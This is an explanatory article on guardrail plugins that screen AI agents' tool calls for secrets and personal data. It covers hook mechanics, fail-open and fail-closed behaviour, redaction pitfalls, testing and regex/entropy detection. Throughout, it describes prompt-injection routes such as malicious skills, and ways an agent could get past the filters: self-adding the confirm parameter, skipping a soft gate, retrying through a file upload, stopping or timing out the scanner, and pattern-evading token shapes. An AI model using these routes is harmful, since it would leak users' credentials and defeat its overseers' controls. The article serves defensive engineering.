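# Guardrail plugins that filter AI agents' tool calls for secrets and personal data

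## What a guardrail plugin does when an agent calls a tool

A guardrail plugin is an add-on for AI agent software. It inspects what the agent sends to its tools and what the tools send back, and it blocks or changes anything that looks like a secret or personal data. A secret is a string that grants access, such as a password, a private key or an API key (a string a program sends to an online service to identify the caller). Personal data, or PII, is information that identifies a person, such as a name, an email address or a social security number. Many of these plugins' errors occur because most of them match text against patterns regardless of what the text is for.

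### Agents, tool calls and hooks

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program that can act on that text, and a tool call connects the model to the program. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a tool call as a structured request, generated by the model, to execute a named function with specific parameters. The function might query a database, run code, transfer money or send a message. The model only writes the request, and the surrounding program carries it out, so a filter can inspect the request as ordinary text before the program acts on it.

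Most of the examples below use OpenClaw, an open-source assistant formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. GitGuardian's *Moltbot personal assistant goes viral and so do your secrets* dates its release to November 2025 and lists uses ranging from booking sports activities and ordering a family's groceries to writing and deploying code. An assistant that does such varied tasks needs credentials for many services.

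A hook is a point in the agent software where added code runs automatically. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* defines hooks as functions that run a developer's code in response to events, such as a tool call or the start of a session. OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* explains that a plugin registers a function under a hook's name, and OpenClaw runs that function whenever it reaches that hook.

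### The path of one call

Suppose a user asks the agent to report a failed build to a status server, and the agent has come across an internal token in a configuration file. The model produces a request along these lines (the token is invented):

```json
{
  "toolName": "exec",
  "params": {
    "command": "curl -d token=INTERNAL_7QK2M9XD4TB8WZ1RF6HN3VC5YJ0PLAGE https://status.example.com/report"
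  }
}
```

Before OpenClaw executes a tool call, such as using its shell tool `exec` to send data to a web address with `curl`, it runs the functions that plugins have registered under the `before_tool_call` hook. It runs them in order of priority, highest first, and passes each one the tool's name and parameters. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, a function can return new parameters, a block with a reason, or a request for approval, which pauses the agent until the user answers. If it returns nothing, the call moves on to any other checks the installation has. A function cannot allow a call that the sandbox or another policy forbids, and OpenClaw treats an explicit "do not block" as no decision.

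If nothing stops the call, the tool runs. Its output then goes through a second hook, `tool_result_persist`, where a plugin can rewrite the result before OpenClaw saves it to the transcript, the stored record of the conversation. The model uses the result to produce its next message or tool call, and the loop repeats.

When the plugin blocks a call, the tool never runs, and the model receives a refusal instead of a result. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual for a Python toolkit that works the same way, notes that the agent can then explain the refusal or try another approach. This is usually desirable, but the block stops only that call, so the agent can still attempt the same thing in a different way.

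Anthropic documents the same sequence for Claude Code, its coding agent, with the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. When the hook, here named `PreToolUse`, fires, Claude Code checks whether the tool is the shell, then whether the command begins with `rm`. It runs the user's script only if both are true. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and prints a decision to deny, so Claude Code cancels the call and shows the model the reason. If the script had printed nothing, the call would have gone on to the normal permission checks.

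Uchibeke argues that instructing the model never to send a secret is not enough, because training shifts the odds of a behaviour but does not guarantee any single output. A hook runs in the surrounding program, so text that persuades the model to request a call does not affect the check on that call. This holds only if the program runs the hook every time, which Uchibeke lists as an assumption. The assumption can fail in mundane ways. For example, the security company Knostic says in *Why we built OpenClaw Shield securing AI agents from themselves* that its own pre-call blocker did not work on OpenClaw version 2026.1.30.

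Hooks that run before and after a tool call are now common in coding agents. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse`; Cursor and GitHub Copilot use nearly the same names. Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* lists `BeforeTool` and `AfterTool`, and Mistral AI's *Hooks* describes scripts that block, audit or rewrite tool calls in the company's command-line agent. The agents also exchange similar messages with these scripts. In a sample from Cursor's *Hooks*, the script receives the tool name `Shell` and the command `npm install`, and replies with "allow" or "deny" and, optionally, a substitute command. Cursor lists scanning for PII or secrets among the intended uses. Copilot's pre-call hook can also allow, deny or modify a call, and its post-call hook can modify the result. Someone who has written a filter for one of these products will therefore find the others familiar,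 though the hooks differ in what they can read and change.

### Three ways for data to get out

The simplest leaks are the agent's own mistakes. Knostic's *OpenClaw Shield preventing secret leaks PII exposure and destructive commands* describes the typical cases, in which an agent opens a `.env` file, where developers keep a project's keys, and prints the raw keys in its answer, or puts credentials into a shell command. Google's *Tailor Gemini CLI to your workflow with hooks* provides a hook script against a similar mistake, in which the agent writes an API key or password into the source code it is editing. In these cases the agent is trying to do its job and no attacker is involved. The secret usually appears in its original form, so a pattern filter is well suited to catching it.

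Other leaks begin with prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions planted in a web page, an email or a downloaded add-on. Uchibeke cites a count by Cisco's threat researchers of more than 824 malicious "skills", which are add-on packages that give the OpenClaw agent new abilities. The malicious skills made up about a fifth of the public registry and carried planted instructions, hidden remote-access programs and routines for stealing tokens. In these cases an attacker can influence what the agent sends and in what form, so a filter tuned to careless leaks may miss the leak.

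In the third route, the user pastes a key into the chat, perhaps inside a long error log. OpenAI's *Hooks* lists blocking accidentally pasted API keys as a use for hooks in Codex. The hook has to run on the user's message, because by the first tool call the key has already gone to the model, and often to disk. OpenClaw's session logs, for example, hold full conversation histories and persist indefinitely unless someone rotates them, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw threat model MAESTRO framework analysis*. OpenClaw's *Hook reference* describes `before_agent_run`, which can inspect the prompt and stop the run before anything reaches the model, but a given plugin may not use it.

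### ClawGuardian

The running example is ClawGuardian, an open-source plugin for OpenClaw. Its readme for version 0.2.2, reproduced on Pkg Stats' *ClawGuardian* page, describes three kinds of detection. The first covers secrets: private keys, tokens, cloud credentials, and API keys for services such as OpenAI, GitHub and Stripe. The second covers personal data: US social security numbers, payment card numbers, email addresses and phone numbers. The third covers destructive commands such as `rm -rf`, and has little to do with leaks.

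Every detection carries a severity level, and the level determines the action. With the settings that the readme proposes, secrets and personal data come out like this:

| Severity | Secrets | Personal data | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Private keys | none | Block |
| High | API keys, tokens, cloud credentials | Social security numbers, card numbers | Redact |
| Medium | none | Email addresses, phone numbers | Warn |

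When the plugin finds a secret or personal data in a tool call, its possible actions include "block", which rejects the whole call, and "redact", which lets the call run with `[REDACTED]` in place of the sensitive text. "Warn" lets the call run unchanged and writes a warning to the log, while "log" lets it run unchanged and records it without a warning. "Confirm" asks the user to approve the call, but it works only for shell commands, so it cannot stop a message that the agent sends through a separate messaging tool.

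With the sixth, "agent-confirm", the plugin blocks the call and tells the agent to send it again with an extra parameter, `_clawguardian_confirm: true`. No human takes part. The second chance may help a careless agent notice what it is about to send, but an agent following planted instructions can just add the parameter.

As the table shows, ClawGuardian records email addresses and phone numbers by default but lets them through. This default is defensible, since an assistant that couldn't pass on an email address would be of little use for correspondence, but it means the plugin won't keep a customer list from leaving. Redaction can also break a tool call. If a command needs an API key to log in to a service, the plugin replaces the key with `[REDACTED]` and the login fails, even if the user wanted it.

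The readme's sample settings include an allowlist that exempts particular tools, sessions or patterns, such as keys that begin with `sk-test-`. They also include custom patterns that add new kinds of secret for the filter to detect, each with its own severity and action.

ClawGuardian reads parameters at `before_tool_call` and cleans results at `tool_result_persist`. A third hook, `before_agent_start`, adds an explanation of the plugin to the model's standing instructions. OpenClaw's current hook catalogue no longer lists a hook by that name, so on a recent installation the model may never receive the explanation, although the refusal message for "agent-confirm" repeats the instruction to retry. The plugin has no hook on the user's message, so it does not check a key pasted into the chat until the agent puts that key into a tool call or a tool returns it.

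Several other projects compete for the same role, including Knostic's OpenClaw Shield. Help Net Security's *SecureClaw* (2026) reports on another, from the security firm Adversa AI, whose co-founder Alex Polyakov complained that most such tools "solve one piece of the problem".

### Reading a pattern

The patterns themselves are mostly regular expressions, a compact notation for describing sets of strings. ClawGuardian's readme includes a simple one as its sample custom pattern:

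`INTERNAL_[A-Z0-9]{32}`

The first nine characters, `INTERNAL_`, match only that exact text. The square brackets match any one character from the set inside them, here the capital letters A to Z and the digits 0 to 9. The number in braces means that the bracketed part repeats 32 times. The whole expression therefore matches `INTERNAL_` followed by any 32 capitals or digits, 41 characters in total.

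The invented token in the `curl` command matches the pattern. The sample settings assign this pattern the action "block", so ClawGuardian would refuse the call. Because the pattern tests only the form of the string, ClawGuardian would refuse it whether the address belonged to a thief or to the company's own server, which may well need the token.

Tokens that differ slightly from that shape can go undetected. With ordinary case-sensitive matching, the expression does not match a token in lower case, one with a hyphen instead of the underscore, or one with only 31 characters after the label. It does match a longer token, since it doesn't require the string to end after the 32 characters that follow the label. But the match covers only the first 41 characters, so a redaction that replaces only the match would leave the rest of the token visible. The expression also matches a dummy value in a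 manual, such as `INTERNAL_` followed by thirty-two X's.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless item that the filter flags, such as the dummy value. In an example from Pydantic, its email pattern matches `git@github.com` in a command for copying source code, and replacing that text breaks the command. A false negative is a real leak that the filter lets through, such as the lower-case token.

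Suppose a filter inspects 10,000 items, of which 100 are real leaks. The figures are made up to show the arithmetic.

| | Real leak | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Let through | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of real leaks that the filter flags, is 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are real leaks, is 80 of 200, or 40%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the filter flags, is 120 of 9,900, or about 1.2%.

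People who judge filters often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. Both count the same 120 mistakes, but the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged, while precision is the share of alarms that are correct. In the table, three out of five alarms are false even though the false-positive rate is only 1.2%, because harmless items are so much more common than leaks. If leaks were ten times rarer, with 10 among the 10,000 items, the same filter would catch 8 of them and raise about 121 false alarms, and its precision would drop to roughly 6%. A vendor can therefore truthfully quote a low false-positive rate for a filter whose alarms are nearly all false.

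## Intercepting the call and acting on a match

A filter can check for secrets in five places: the user's message, the arguments of a tool call, the tool's result, the saved transcript, and the network traffic to the company that runs the model. The text it can read and the kind of harm it can prevent differ in each place.

| Place | Text the filter reads | What it can prevent | Hook in current OpenClaw |
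|---|---|---|---|
| User message | The prompt, including pasted text | The model receiving the prompt | `before_agent_run` |
| Tool arguments | The tool's name and parameters | The tool call | `before_tool_call` |
| Tool result | The tool's output | The model receiving the output | Tool-result middleware |
| Saved transcript | A message on its way to disk | Storage of the secret | `tool_result_persist`, `before_message_write` |
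| Network gateway | The whole request to the model provider | The provider receiving the secret | `before_model_request`, or a separate proxy |

### The user's message

OpenClaw's `before_agent_run` receives the assembled prompt, the loaded conversation history and the model's standing instructions. It can only pass or block the run, so it cannot cut out a pasted key and send the rest. When it blocks a run, OpenClaw saves replacement text and keeps the original out of the transcript.

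Claude Code's equivalent, `UserPromptSubmit`, can keep a prompt from reaching the model but not from being saved to disk. By default, the block message ends with the full text of the prompt, and Claude Code writes that message to the session's transcript file. A hook can leave the prompt out of the message by setting `suppressOriginalPrompt`, but according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the text can still remain in the transcript and in the prompt history. Someone who has pasted a live key should therefore clear those files or replace the key, even if the hook blocked the prompt.

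Claude Code users can also attach a file by typing `@` and its name. The program inserts the file's contents into the prompt without a tool call, so a `PreToolUse` hook that guards file reading never runs. A deny rule can protect particular paths. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FILE_MENTIONS=1` turns off this insertion for all files, so the model has to fetch mentioned files with its ordinary tools, which trigger the hook.

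OpenClaw has a different gap, because it can hand a conversation to other agent software, such as Codex, and does not guarantee that every such runtime calls every hook. It advises against relying on `before_agent_run` with Codex or Copilot. Even on a supported runtime, OpenClaw ignores a third-party plugin's hook unless the user has given the plugin permission to read conversations. The plugin can fall back on `message_received`, as Knostic's openclaw-shield does, but that hook only lets the plugin observe messages, so openclaw-shield flags a pasted secret in a log while the message continues to the model.

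### The arguments of a tool call

The pre-call hook is the natural place to stop a leak, since the tool has not yet sent anything. The openclaw-shield developers built a blocker on this hook, but it never fired. Goldberg's *Building openclaw-shield* explains that OpenClaw v2026.1.30 defined `before_tool_call`, accepted registrations for it and contained a function to run the registered code, but nothing in the path that executes tools called that function. The missing code existed only in the development version, v2026.2.1, whose source the developers had been reading while their installation ran the older release. They confirmed this by searching the installed files for the missing function's name and finding nothing.

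The release defined 14 hooks but called only 3 of them: `before_agent_start`, `message_received` and `tool_result_persist`. A plugin could therefore load and register its blocker without blocking any tool calls.

As a workaround, Knostic gave the agent an extra tool, `knostic_guard`, with instructions to call it before running any shell command or reading a file. The tool inspects the proposed action and returns ALLOWED or DENIED. In Knostic's test, the agent called the tool before deleting a file, received DENIED and left the file alone. Without the gate, an agent that had been given a security policy still ran `rm` when the user asked it to. These are single demonstrations with a cooperative agent. Goldberg calls the gate soft enforcement because an adversarial prompt could persuade the agent to skip it, which would leave the action unchecked.

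According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the hook now runs and can stop a call. Goldberg expected openclaw-shield to stay effective for days at most without updates, and the hooks it uses have indeed changed. `before_agent_start`, which did run on v2026.1.30, is no longer in the catalogue.

Three details of the current hook can still make a filter fail. The first is how the plugin registers the hook. OpenClaw has two registration functions, `api.on` and `api.registerHook`, but only `api.on` works for `before_tool_call`. If a plugin uses `api.registerHook` instead, OpenClaw gives a warning and never runs the filter.

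A later plugin can also undo an earlier plugin's rewrite. OpenClaw gives each plugin a copy of the original parameters, without any earlier plugin's changes, and uses the last rewrite. For example, a guardrail plugin might replace a token in a `curl` command with `[REDACTED]`, and a second plugin with lower priority might then add a time limit to the same command. The second plugin starts from the original text, so the command that runs has the time limit but still contains the token. Blocking the call avoids this problem because a block is final and OpenClaw skips the remaining plugins.

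An OpenClaw plugin can block calls to Codex's own tools but can't rewrite their parameters, so a filter that relies on redaction needs a different action for those tools.

Coverage also depends on which tools the hook applies to. In Claude Code, a developer can narrow a hook with a matcher, which tests the tool's name. A hook with the matcher `Bash` never runs on a Windows machine without Git Bash, because the agent there uses a separate PowerShell tool. The matcher `mcp__memory__.*` covers every tool of an external server called "memory", but the shorter `mcp__memory` matches none of them. A secret can leave through any tool that writes or sends data, so a leak filter should normally run on all such tools. Both products run a hook on every tool if the developer omits the matcher.

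Even with full coverage, the hook receives only what the model wrote, such as the text of a command, and not the data that the command then reads. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA's security guidance that an application loses visibility once control passes to a subprocess.

### The tool's result and the saved transcript

openclaw-shield cleaned tool results at `tool_result_persist`, one of the three hooks that ran. But OpenClaw calls that hook when it saves a result, and the model has the raw text by then. For the rest of that turn, Goldberg found, the model could repeat the secret in its answer, and the hook that might have caught the answer, `message_sending`, never ran either. Knostic still counts its redaction test as a success, since the agent mentioned an AWS key in a file without printing it. Given the timing, the model had the key and happened not to repeat it. The test shows that the transcript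 was clean, which is a weaker result.

OpenClaw's *Agent harness attempt runtime* describes a separate mechanism in current OpenClaw, tool-result middleware, which transforms a result before the agent software passes it to the model. A plugin must declare in its manifest which runtimes it covers, and the user must explicitly enable the plugin. OpenClaw's *Codex harness*, from the documentation shipped with version 2026.5.7, distinguishes this middleware from the older `tool_result_persist` hook, which changes only the saved record. The timing gap would therefore still affect any plugin, including ClawGuardian, that cleans results only at the older hook. It would help anyone choosing an OpenClaw plugin to check which mechanism it uses.

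Error messages need the same filtering as successful results, because a failed database call can return a connection string with the password in it. The result guard in Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* checks error messages from failed tools, since they also reach the model. The result scan in the JavaScript toolkit described in Warlock.js' *Guardrails* skips failed calls.

Cleaning the transcript is still worth doing because the file can outlast the conversation by months. However, the hooks for it are synchronous, so they must return an answer at once and cannot wait for an outside service. If a plugin returns a promise (a result that will arrive later), OpenClaw ignores it, with a warning in current versions and silently in v2026.1.30. Filters at this point therefore tend to be simple pattern filters, such as cdot65's *prisma-airs-tool-redact*, which masks text with regular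 expressions and cannot block. `before_message_write` can stop a message from being written to disk, but the tool has already run by then.

Redacting a tool call's arguments may also leave the secret in the record. In Pydantic's toolkit, the tool runs with the cleaned arguments, but the message history keeps the model's originals. When Codex runs its own tools inside OpenClaw, Codex keeps the record. According to OpenClaw's *Codex hook boundaries*, OpenClaw can copy selected events from that record but cannot rewrite it unless Codex provides a way.

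Claude Code's `MessageDisplay` hook can hide API keys in the model's answers on the screen, but the transcript and the model keep the original text. The hook therefore protects against little more than someone looking over the user's shoulder.

### The network gateway

A gateway is a program that the agent's network traffic passes through. KeyClaw is a gateway that runs on the user's machine, between the agent and the model provider. It finds secrets in each outgoing request, replaces them with placeholders, stores each secret and its placeholder in an encrypted local vault, and puts the real values back into the model's responses. Because the request contains everything the model is about to read, a filter in this position covers pasted keys, `@`-mentioned files and tool results, regardless of which hooks the agent software calls.

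The arrangement protects secrets from the provider but does little to control the agent's tools. If a planted instruction leads the model to write a command that posts the placeholder to an attacker's server, the gateway restores the real key in the model's response and the tool sends it. Such a gateway therefore also needs a pre-call hook to check the restored command before the tool runs.

OpenClaw has a hook in a similar position, `before_model_request`, which can rewrite or withhold the final request to the provider. It is off for every plugin until the user enables it in that plugin's settings.

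Other gateways control what the tools send. Uchibeke describes ceLLMate, which maps a browser agent's web requests to actions and blocks any that a policy does not allow. In its evaluation, it stopped all 12 emulated injection attacks, a small sample, and added 7 to 15% to response times. This type of control works best for restricting where requests go and what kind they are. It is less useful when the agent puts a secret into a request that the policy permits.

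### When the filter itself breaks

When a filter breaks, it fails open if it lets the call through and fails closed if it blocks the call. Many filters don't show users which they do, and users find out only when something leaks.

ClawWall is an OpenClaw plugin that hands each outgoing tool call to a separate scanning program on the same machine. ClawHub's *Clawguard Skill* (2026) presents an automated audit from 10 May that examined the plugin's files without running them. With the default settings, the plugin waits up to five seconds for the scanner. If the scanner has crashed or cannot be reached, the plugin allows the call, so the user may believe that the filter is active while nothing scans the calls.

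OpenClaw now blocks a tool call if a plugin's `before_tool_call` code throws an error or takes longer than 15 seconds. This safeguard would not help here, because ClawWall catches its own error and returns "allow" well within the limit, which OpenClaw receives as an ordinary decision. The audit suggests switching on ClawWall's `blockOnError` setting to fix this.

The audit found a related weakness at startup. If any program is already listening on port 8642, ClawWall treats it as its scanner without checking, so another local program could receive the content of the agent's tool calls. The installer also falls back to the newest available version of the scanner if it cannot get the expected one, so the code that reads every outgoing call may differ from the code that anyone reviewed. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated more generally that guardrail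 plugins run with high privileges and that attackers can compromise the plugins themselves, for instance through an update.

Defaults differ from product to product, and between hooks in the same product:

| Filter or hook | After a crash | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw `before_tool_call` | Blocks the call | Blocks after 15 seconds |
| OpenClaw `tool_result_persist` | Logs the error and ignores the failed rewrite | No timeout applies |
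| OpenClaw `message_sending` | Skips the failed filter | Skips it after 15 seconds |
| Claude Code `PreToolUse` script, default | Call continues | Call continues after 10 minutes |
| The same script with `"onFailure": "block"` | Blocks the call | Blocks after 10 minutes |
| ClawWall, default | Call continues | Call continues after 5 seconds |

An OpenClaw plugin may fail closed on arguments and fail open on the transcript. The documentation has also changed. In May 2026, OpenClaw wrote that it would abort a plugin that exceeded its configured time limit and move on to the next, which amounts to failing open.

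Claude Code hooks are easy to get wrong because a script has to report a block with exit code 2. Exit code 1 usually signals failure on Unix systems, but Claude Code treats it as a fault in the hook and, by default, lets the call continue. The call also continues if the script crashes on an unusual character, or if Claude Code can't find the script because someone mistyped its path. Since version 2.1.295, the setting `"onFailure": "block"` stops the call in all these cases.

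Even with that setting, a refusal can fail to block a call. A script may also refuse a call by exiting with code 0 and printing a decision in JSON, a structured text format. If anything else appears before the JSON, such as a greeting from the user's shell profile, Claude Code reads the whole output as plain text. Under Anthropic's rules, plain text with exit code 0 counts as success, so `onFailure` does not apply and the refusal has no effect. Exit code 2 is safer for a filter because it blocks the call whatever the script prints.

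Uchibeke makes failing closed a design rule. If the authorisation service is unavailable, the call does not run, and an operator who overrides this leaves a record in the audit log. The OpenClaw plugin described in cdot65's *Hook Lifecycle (v2.1.0)* relies on an outside scanning service and also blocks on scan errors by default. If a Warlock.js detector throws an error, the toolkit instead records the fault and continues, so that one detector's outage doesn't abort every agent run.

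The argument for failing open is strongest when the scanner is a remote service that can have outages. Users will soon uninstall a filter that halts all their work several times a week. But a filter that fails open has lower recall the more often it is down. If it catches 80% of leaks while running and runs 95% of the time, it catches 76% overall, provided that its outages are unrelated to the leaks.

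That condition does not hold under attack. An agent that has a shell and follows planted instructions may be able to stop a local scanner, or send it an argument so large that it times out. For a pattern filter that runs inside the agent software, failing closed is the better default because failures should be rare and blocking calls when they occur causes little disruption. With a remote scanner, a reasonable compromise is to fail closed on tools that can send data out, including the shell, and fail open on the rest.

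### Blocking, redacting, warning

Blocking is the only automatic action that reliably keeps the matched text from leaving. It also stops any useful work the call would have done, and it does not prevent the agent from trying again. After a refused `curl` command, the agent might write the same data to a file and upload the file, and the filter would have to catch the secret again in whatever form it takes.

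The wording of the refusal influences what the agent does next. A message like "This command contains an internal token; refer to it as `$STATUS_TOKEN` instead" gives a careful agent a safe way to finish the job. The refusal should not repeat the matched text, because the message goes into the model's context and usually into the transcript. It also should not describe the pattern in detail, because an agent under an attacker's influence could use the description to avoid a match.

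For the most serious matches, a developer can end the whole run. A guard in Pydantic's toolkit does this by raising an error called `ToolBlocked`, and a Claude Code hook does it by returning `"continue": false`. Ending the run blocks the call and prevents the agent from trying again, but it leaves the task unfinished.

Redaction is attractive because it lets the call run, but the plugin has to put the cleaned text back exactly where it found the secret. According to ClawHub's audit, ClawWall joins all of a call's arguments into one text and scans that. If it finds a secret, it puts the entire cleaned text into the first argument, wherever the secret was, and leaves the other arguments unchanged.

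For example, an email tool might take the arguments `subject` and `body`, in that order. If the subject is "Build failed" and the body contains a token, the scanner finds the token in the combined text and masks it. The plugin then writes the combined, masked text into the subject line, so the email goes out with a garbled subject and the token still in the body. If the recipient's address were the first argument, the email would probably fail to send. A call with a single argument would work correctly, which is presumably why a quick trial with a shell command might not reveal the fault. The audit recommends mapping each redaction back to its own argument, or blocking the call when that is impossible.

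Warlock.js blocks any tool call whose arguments would otherwise be redacted, on the grounds that rewriting them would change the call's effects unpredictably. Pydantic allows the rewrite. Blocking is better for commands, files and anything else a program will read. `[REDACTED]` does little harm in a chat message or support ticket, since a person will read it.

A configuration file shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the user asks the agent to set up reporting to the status server, and the plugin's action for internal tokens is "redact". The agent calls its file-writing tool with this content, which holds the same invented token as the earlier `curl` command:

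```
STATUS_URL=https://status.example.com/report
STATUS_TOKEN=INTERNAL_7QK2M9XD4TB8WZ1RF6HN3VC5YJ0PLAGE
```

The plugin finds the token and replaces it, and the tool writes this to disk:

```
STATUS_URL=https://status.example.com/report
STATUS_TOKEN=[REDACTED]
```

The tool reports success because it did write a file, and the agent tells the user the job is done. Later the reporting program starts and sends `[REDACTED]` as its token, which the server rejects. No secret was leaving the machine, so the plugin broke the program without protecting anything.

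The fault is also hard to debug. If the agent opens the file, it reads `STATUS_TOKEN=[REDACTED]`. A plugin that also redacts results would show the same line for a file containing a valid token, so the agent can't tell whether the file is damaged or just masked. If the agent writes the token again, the plugin replaces it again.

Redacting results before the model reads them can cause the same damage even when nothing in the call's arguments matches. For example, an agent may receive a working configuration file with every key masked, change one unrelated line, and write the whole file back. The placeholders then overwrite the real keys, which are lost if the file held the only copy.

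Several designs avoid this. The filter can block the write and suggest that the file refer to an environment variable, a value that the operating system supplies when the program starts. An administrator can exempt writes to particular local files that never leave the machine. Labelled placeholders, such as the `[REDACTED:aws_access_key]` that openclaw-shield inserts, are easier to recognise than a bare `[REDACTED]`, and a filter can block any file write that contains one. KeyClaw's placeholders do not cause the problem as long as the gateway restores the real values on the way back. A sample hook from Anthropic blocks the agent from creating any `.env` file.

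A warning does not stop the tool from sending the data. By the time anyone reads the log, they can only replace the key or tell the people affected. The log can also expose secrets. For example, openclaw-shield records a preview of every incoming message, which can contain the secret that the plugin flags. Warnings are still useful during a trial period. Warlock.js recommends running every detector in a recording mode first, then adjusting the settings before any of them begins to block.

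ClawGuardian's "agent-confirm" and Knostic's gate tool both depend on the agent's cooperation. If the agent does nothing, agent-confirm keeps the call blocked, whereas an agent that ignores Knostic's gate runs its command unchecked. Agent-confirm is therefore better, but the agent still approves its own call. A decision that needs independent judgement has to go to the user or to a separate model.

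### Testing an installation

A short test with fake secrets can reveal most of these faults. The tester makes up strings that match the filter's patterns but give access to nothing, and uses a different one in each step. If a string turns up later, the tester can tell which step leaked it.

1. Check that the plugin's hooks are registered, with `openclaw plugins inspect <id> --runtime --json` in OpenClaw or `/hooks` in Claude Code. This confirms registration only. On v2026.1.30 a registered pre-call hook still never ran.
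2. Start a small listener on the same machine and ask the agent to send it a fake secret with a shell command. Judge the result by what the listener received, since the agent's own account may be wrong.
3. Repeat with a tool that takes several arguments and put the secret in the last one. ClawHub's audit recommends this kind of test for ClawWall.
4. Put a fake secret in a file, have the agent read the file, and ask for the secret's last four characters. A correct answer means that the model received the raw text. Then search the transcript on disk for the whole string.
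5. Paste a fake secret into the chat and, if the filter blocks the message, search the transcript and the prompt history for it.
6. Break the filter on purpose by stopping its scanning service or renaming its script, then ask for a harmless command such as `ls`. If the filter fails closed, the command does not run.
7. Restore the filter and have the agent write a fake key into a configuration file. Open the file and check whether it contains the key, a placeholder, or nothing because the filter blocked the write.

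The tester should run the whole sequence again after every update to the agent software or the plugin.

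## Writing patterns that find secrets

A hook that runs on every call stops only the secrets that its filter detects. A filter can detect a secret by its provider's prefix, a nearby keyword, the apparent randomness of its characters, or a checksum inside it, or by checking with the provider whether it works. Most filters combine several of these methods, because each one alone misses too many secrets or raises too many false alarms.

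### Provider prefixes

Many providers start all their keys with a fixed prefix, and these keys are the easiest to find. The formats below come from GitGuardian's *SendGrid Key*, Semgrep's *Secrets Story* (2025) and *Rules Reference*, a published list of scanner rules.

| Key | Shape |
|---|---|
| AWS access key ID | `AKIA` and 16 characters |
| Google Cloud API key | `AIza` and 35 characters |
| GitHub personal access token (classic) | `ghp_` and 36 letters or digits |
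| DigitalOcean personal access token | `dop_v1_` and 64 hexadecimal digits |
| SendGrid API key | `SG.`, 22 characters, a dot, 43 characters |

A rule for the GitHub token is `ghp_[a-zA-Z0-9]{36}`. Hardly any ordinary text has that shape, so the rule needs no other evidence.

Short prefixes are less reliable because they can also match ordinary text. Semgrep, a security company that sells a secret scanner, gives the example of a web address containing `css-paint-api-` and a long identifier, which fits the format of keys that begin with `api-`. Providers also share prefixes. Stripe and Apideck both use `sk_live_`, and DeepSeek's keys begin with `sk-`, as OpenAI's older ones do. A filter that only blocks secrets can ignore this overlap, since the string is a secret whichever provider issued it. OpenAI's newer keys avoid the overlap by including `T3BlbkFJ` in the middle, which is "OpenAI" in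 base64 (a way of writing data with 64 ordinary characters).

After the prefix, the rule must specify the right characters and length. A mistake here can do more harm than the subtler faults described below. The rule *detected-sendgrid-api-key* in Semgrep's public registry uses the pattern `SG\.[a-zA-Z0-9]{22}\.[a-zA-Z0-9-]{43}\b`. The second set of brackets leaves out the underscore, which SendGrid keys can contain, as GitGuardian's sample key does. If the last 43 characters are drawn at random from 64 possible characters, about half of all keys have an underscore there, and the rule misses all of them.

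Semgrep recommends a separate rule with an exact length for each type of token, because a loose rule such as "36 to 255 characters" flags more harmless text. But exact-length rules need upkeep. The sample Stripe rule in GitLab's *Rule Development Process*, the company's guide for rule authors, requires exactly 99 characters after `sk_live_`. Stripe's older keys have 24, so detecting them takes a second rule.

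### Nearby keywords

Some keys have no prefix. An API key for Datadog, a monitoring service, is 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), and so is every MD5 file hash. GitLab therefore flags such a string only in something like an assignment, with a name such as `dd_api_key` on the left and the digits on the right. Its tooling generates 14 spellings of the name from the keywords "datadog" or "dd", "api" and "key". The pattern allows up to eight characters on either side of the `:` or `=`.

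GitLab warns that these rules miss keys in comments and function arguments. This matters more for a guardrail plugin than for a repository scanner, because agents mostly write commands rather than assignments. For example, the generated spellings include `dd-api-key` and `Dd-Api-Key` but not `DD-API-KEY`, the spelling used in Datadog's documentation for the header that carries the key. The rule would miss a `curl` command with that header and a live key unless it ignored case.

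Keywords can also appear in an unexpected place or name the wrong service. Semgrep describes a rule that looks for "deepseek" shortly before the API key. Many developers reach DeepSeek through OpenAI's client library, where the word appears only after the key, in the server's address. Others store a DeepSeek key in a variable called `openai_api_key`. Searching the whole file for the keyword helps when the word comes after the key, but not when the variable is misnamed.

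In a tool call, the only keyword indicating a secret may be the name of an argument. If the agent passes 32 hexadecimal digits as `api_key`, a plugin that scans only the value can't tell that the digits are a secret. The plugin should scan the name and value together.

The keyword requirement can rarely be dropped. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanner with 134 prefix rules and 52 rules that need a keyword. Gorijala found that a rival tool with generic patterns for 32-digit and base64 strings raised 1,402 false alarms.

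### Entropy

Rules for values with no known format often include a randomness test. The generic rule in Debian's *generic.toml*, a test configuration from the open-source scanner Gitleaks, matches a word such as "key", "token" or "password", followed by an assignment sign and a value of 10 to 150 characters. It flags the value only if its entropy is at least 3.5 bits per character. SecretSifter has the same default threshold.

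The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

`H = −Σ p(c) × log2 p(c)`

The sum runs over the distinct characters in the string, and p(c) is the fraction of the string's characters that are c. The leak detector published by the Dart programming language project computes exactly this.

Take the identifier `ThisIsAReallyLongString`, which no one would call a secret. It has 23 characters. If capitals count separately, 13 characters appear once and five (i, s, l, n and g) appear twice:

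`H = 13 × (1/23) × log2(23) + 5 × (2/23) × log2(23/2) = 2.557 + 1.532 ≈ 4.09 bits`

The identifier scores well above the 3.5 threshold. Converting it to lower case first would reduce its score to 3.47, so two filters with the same threshold can give different results for the same string if only one of them converts it.

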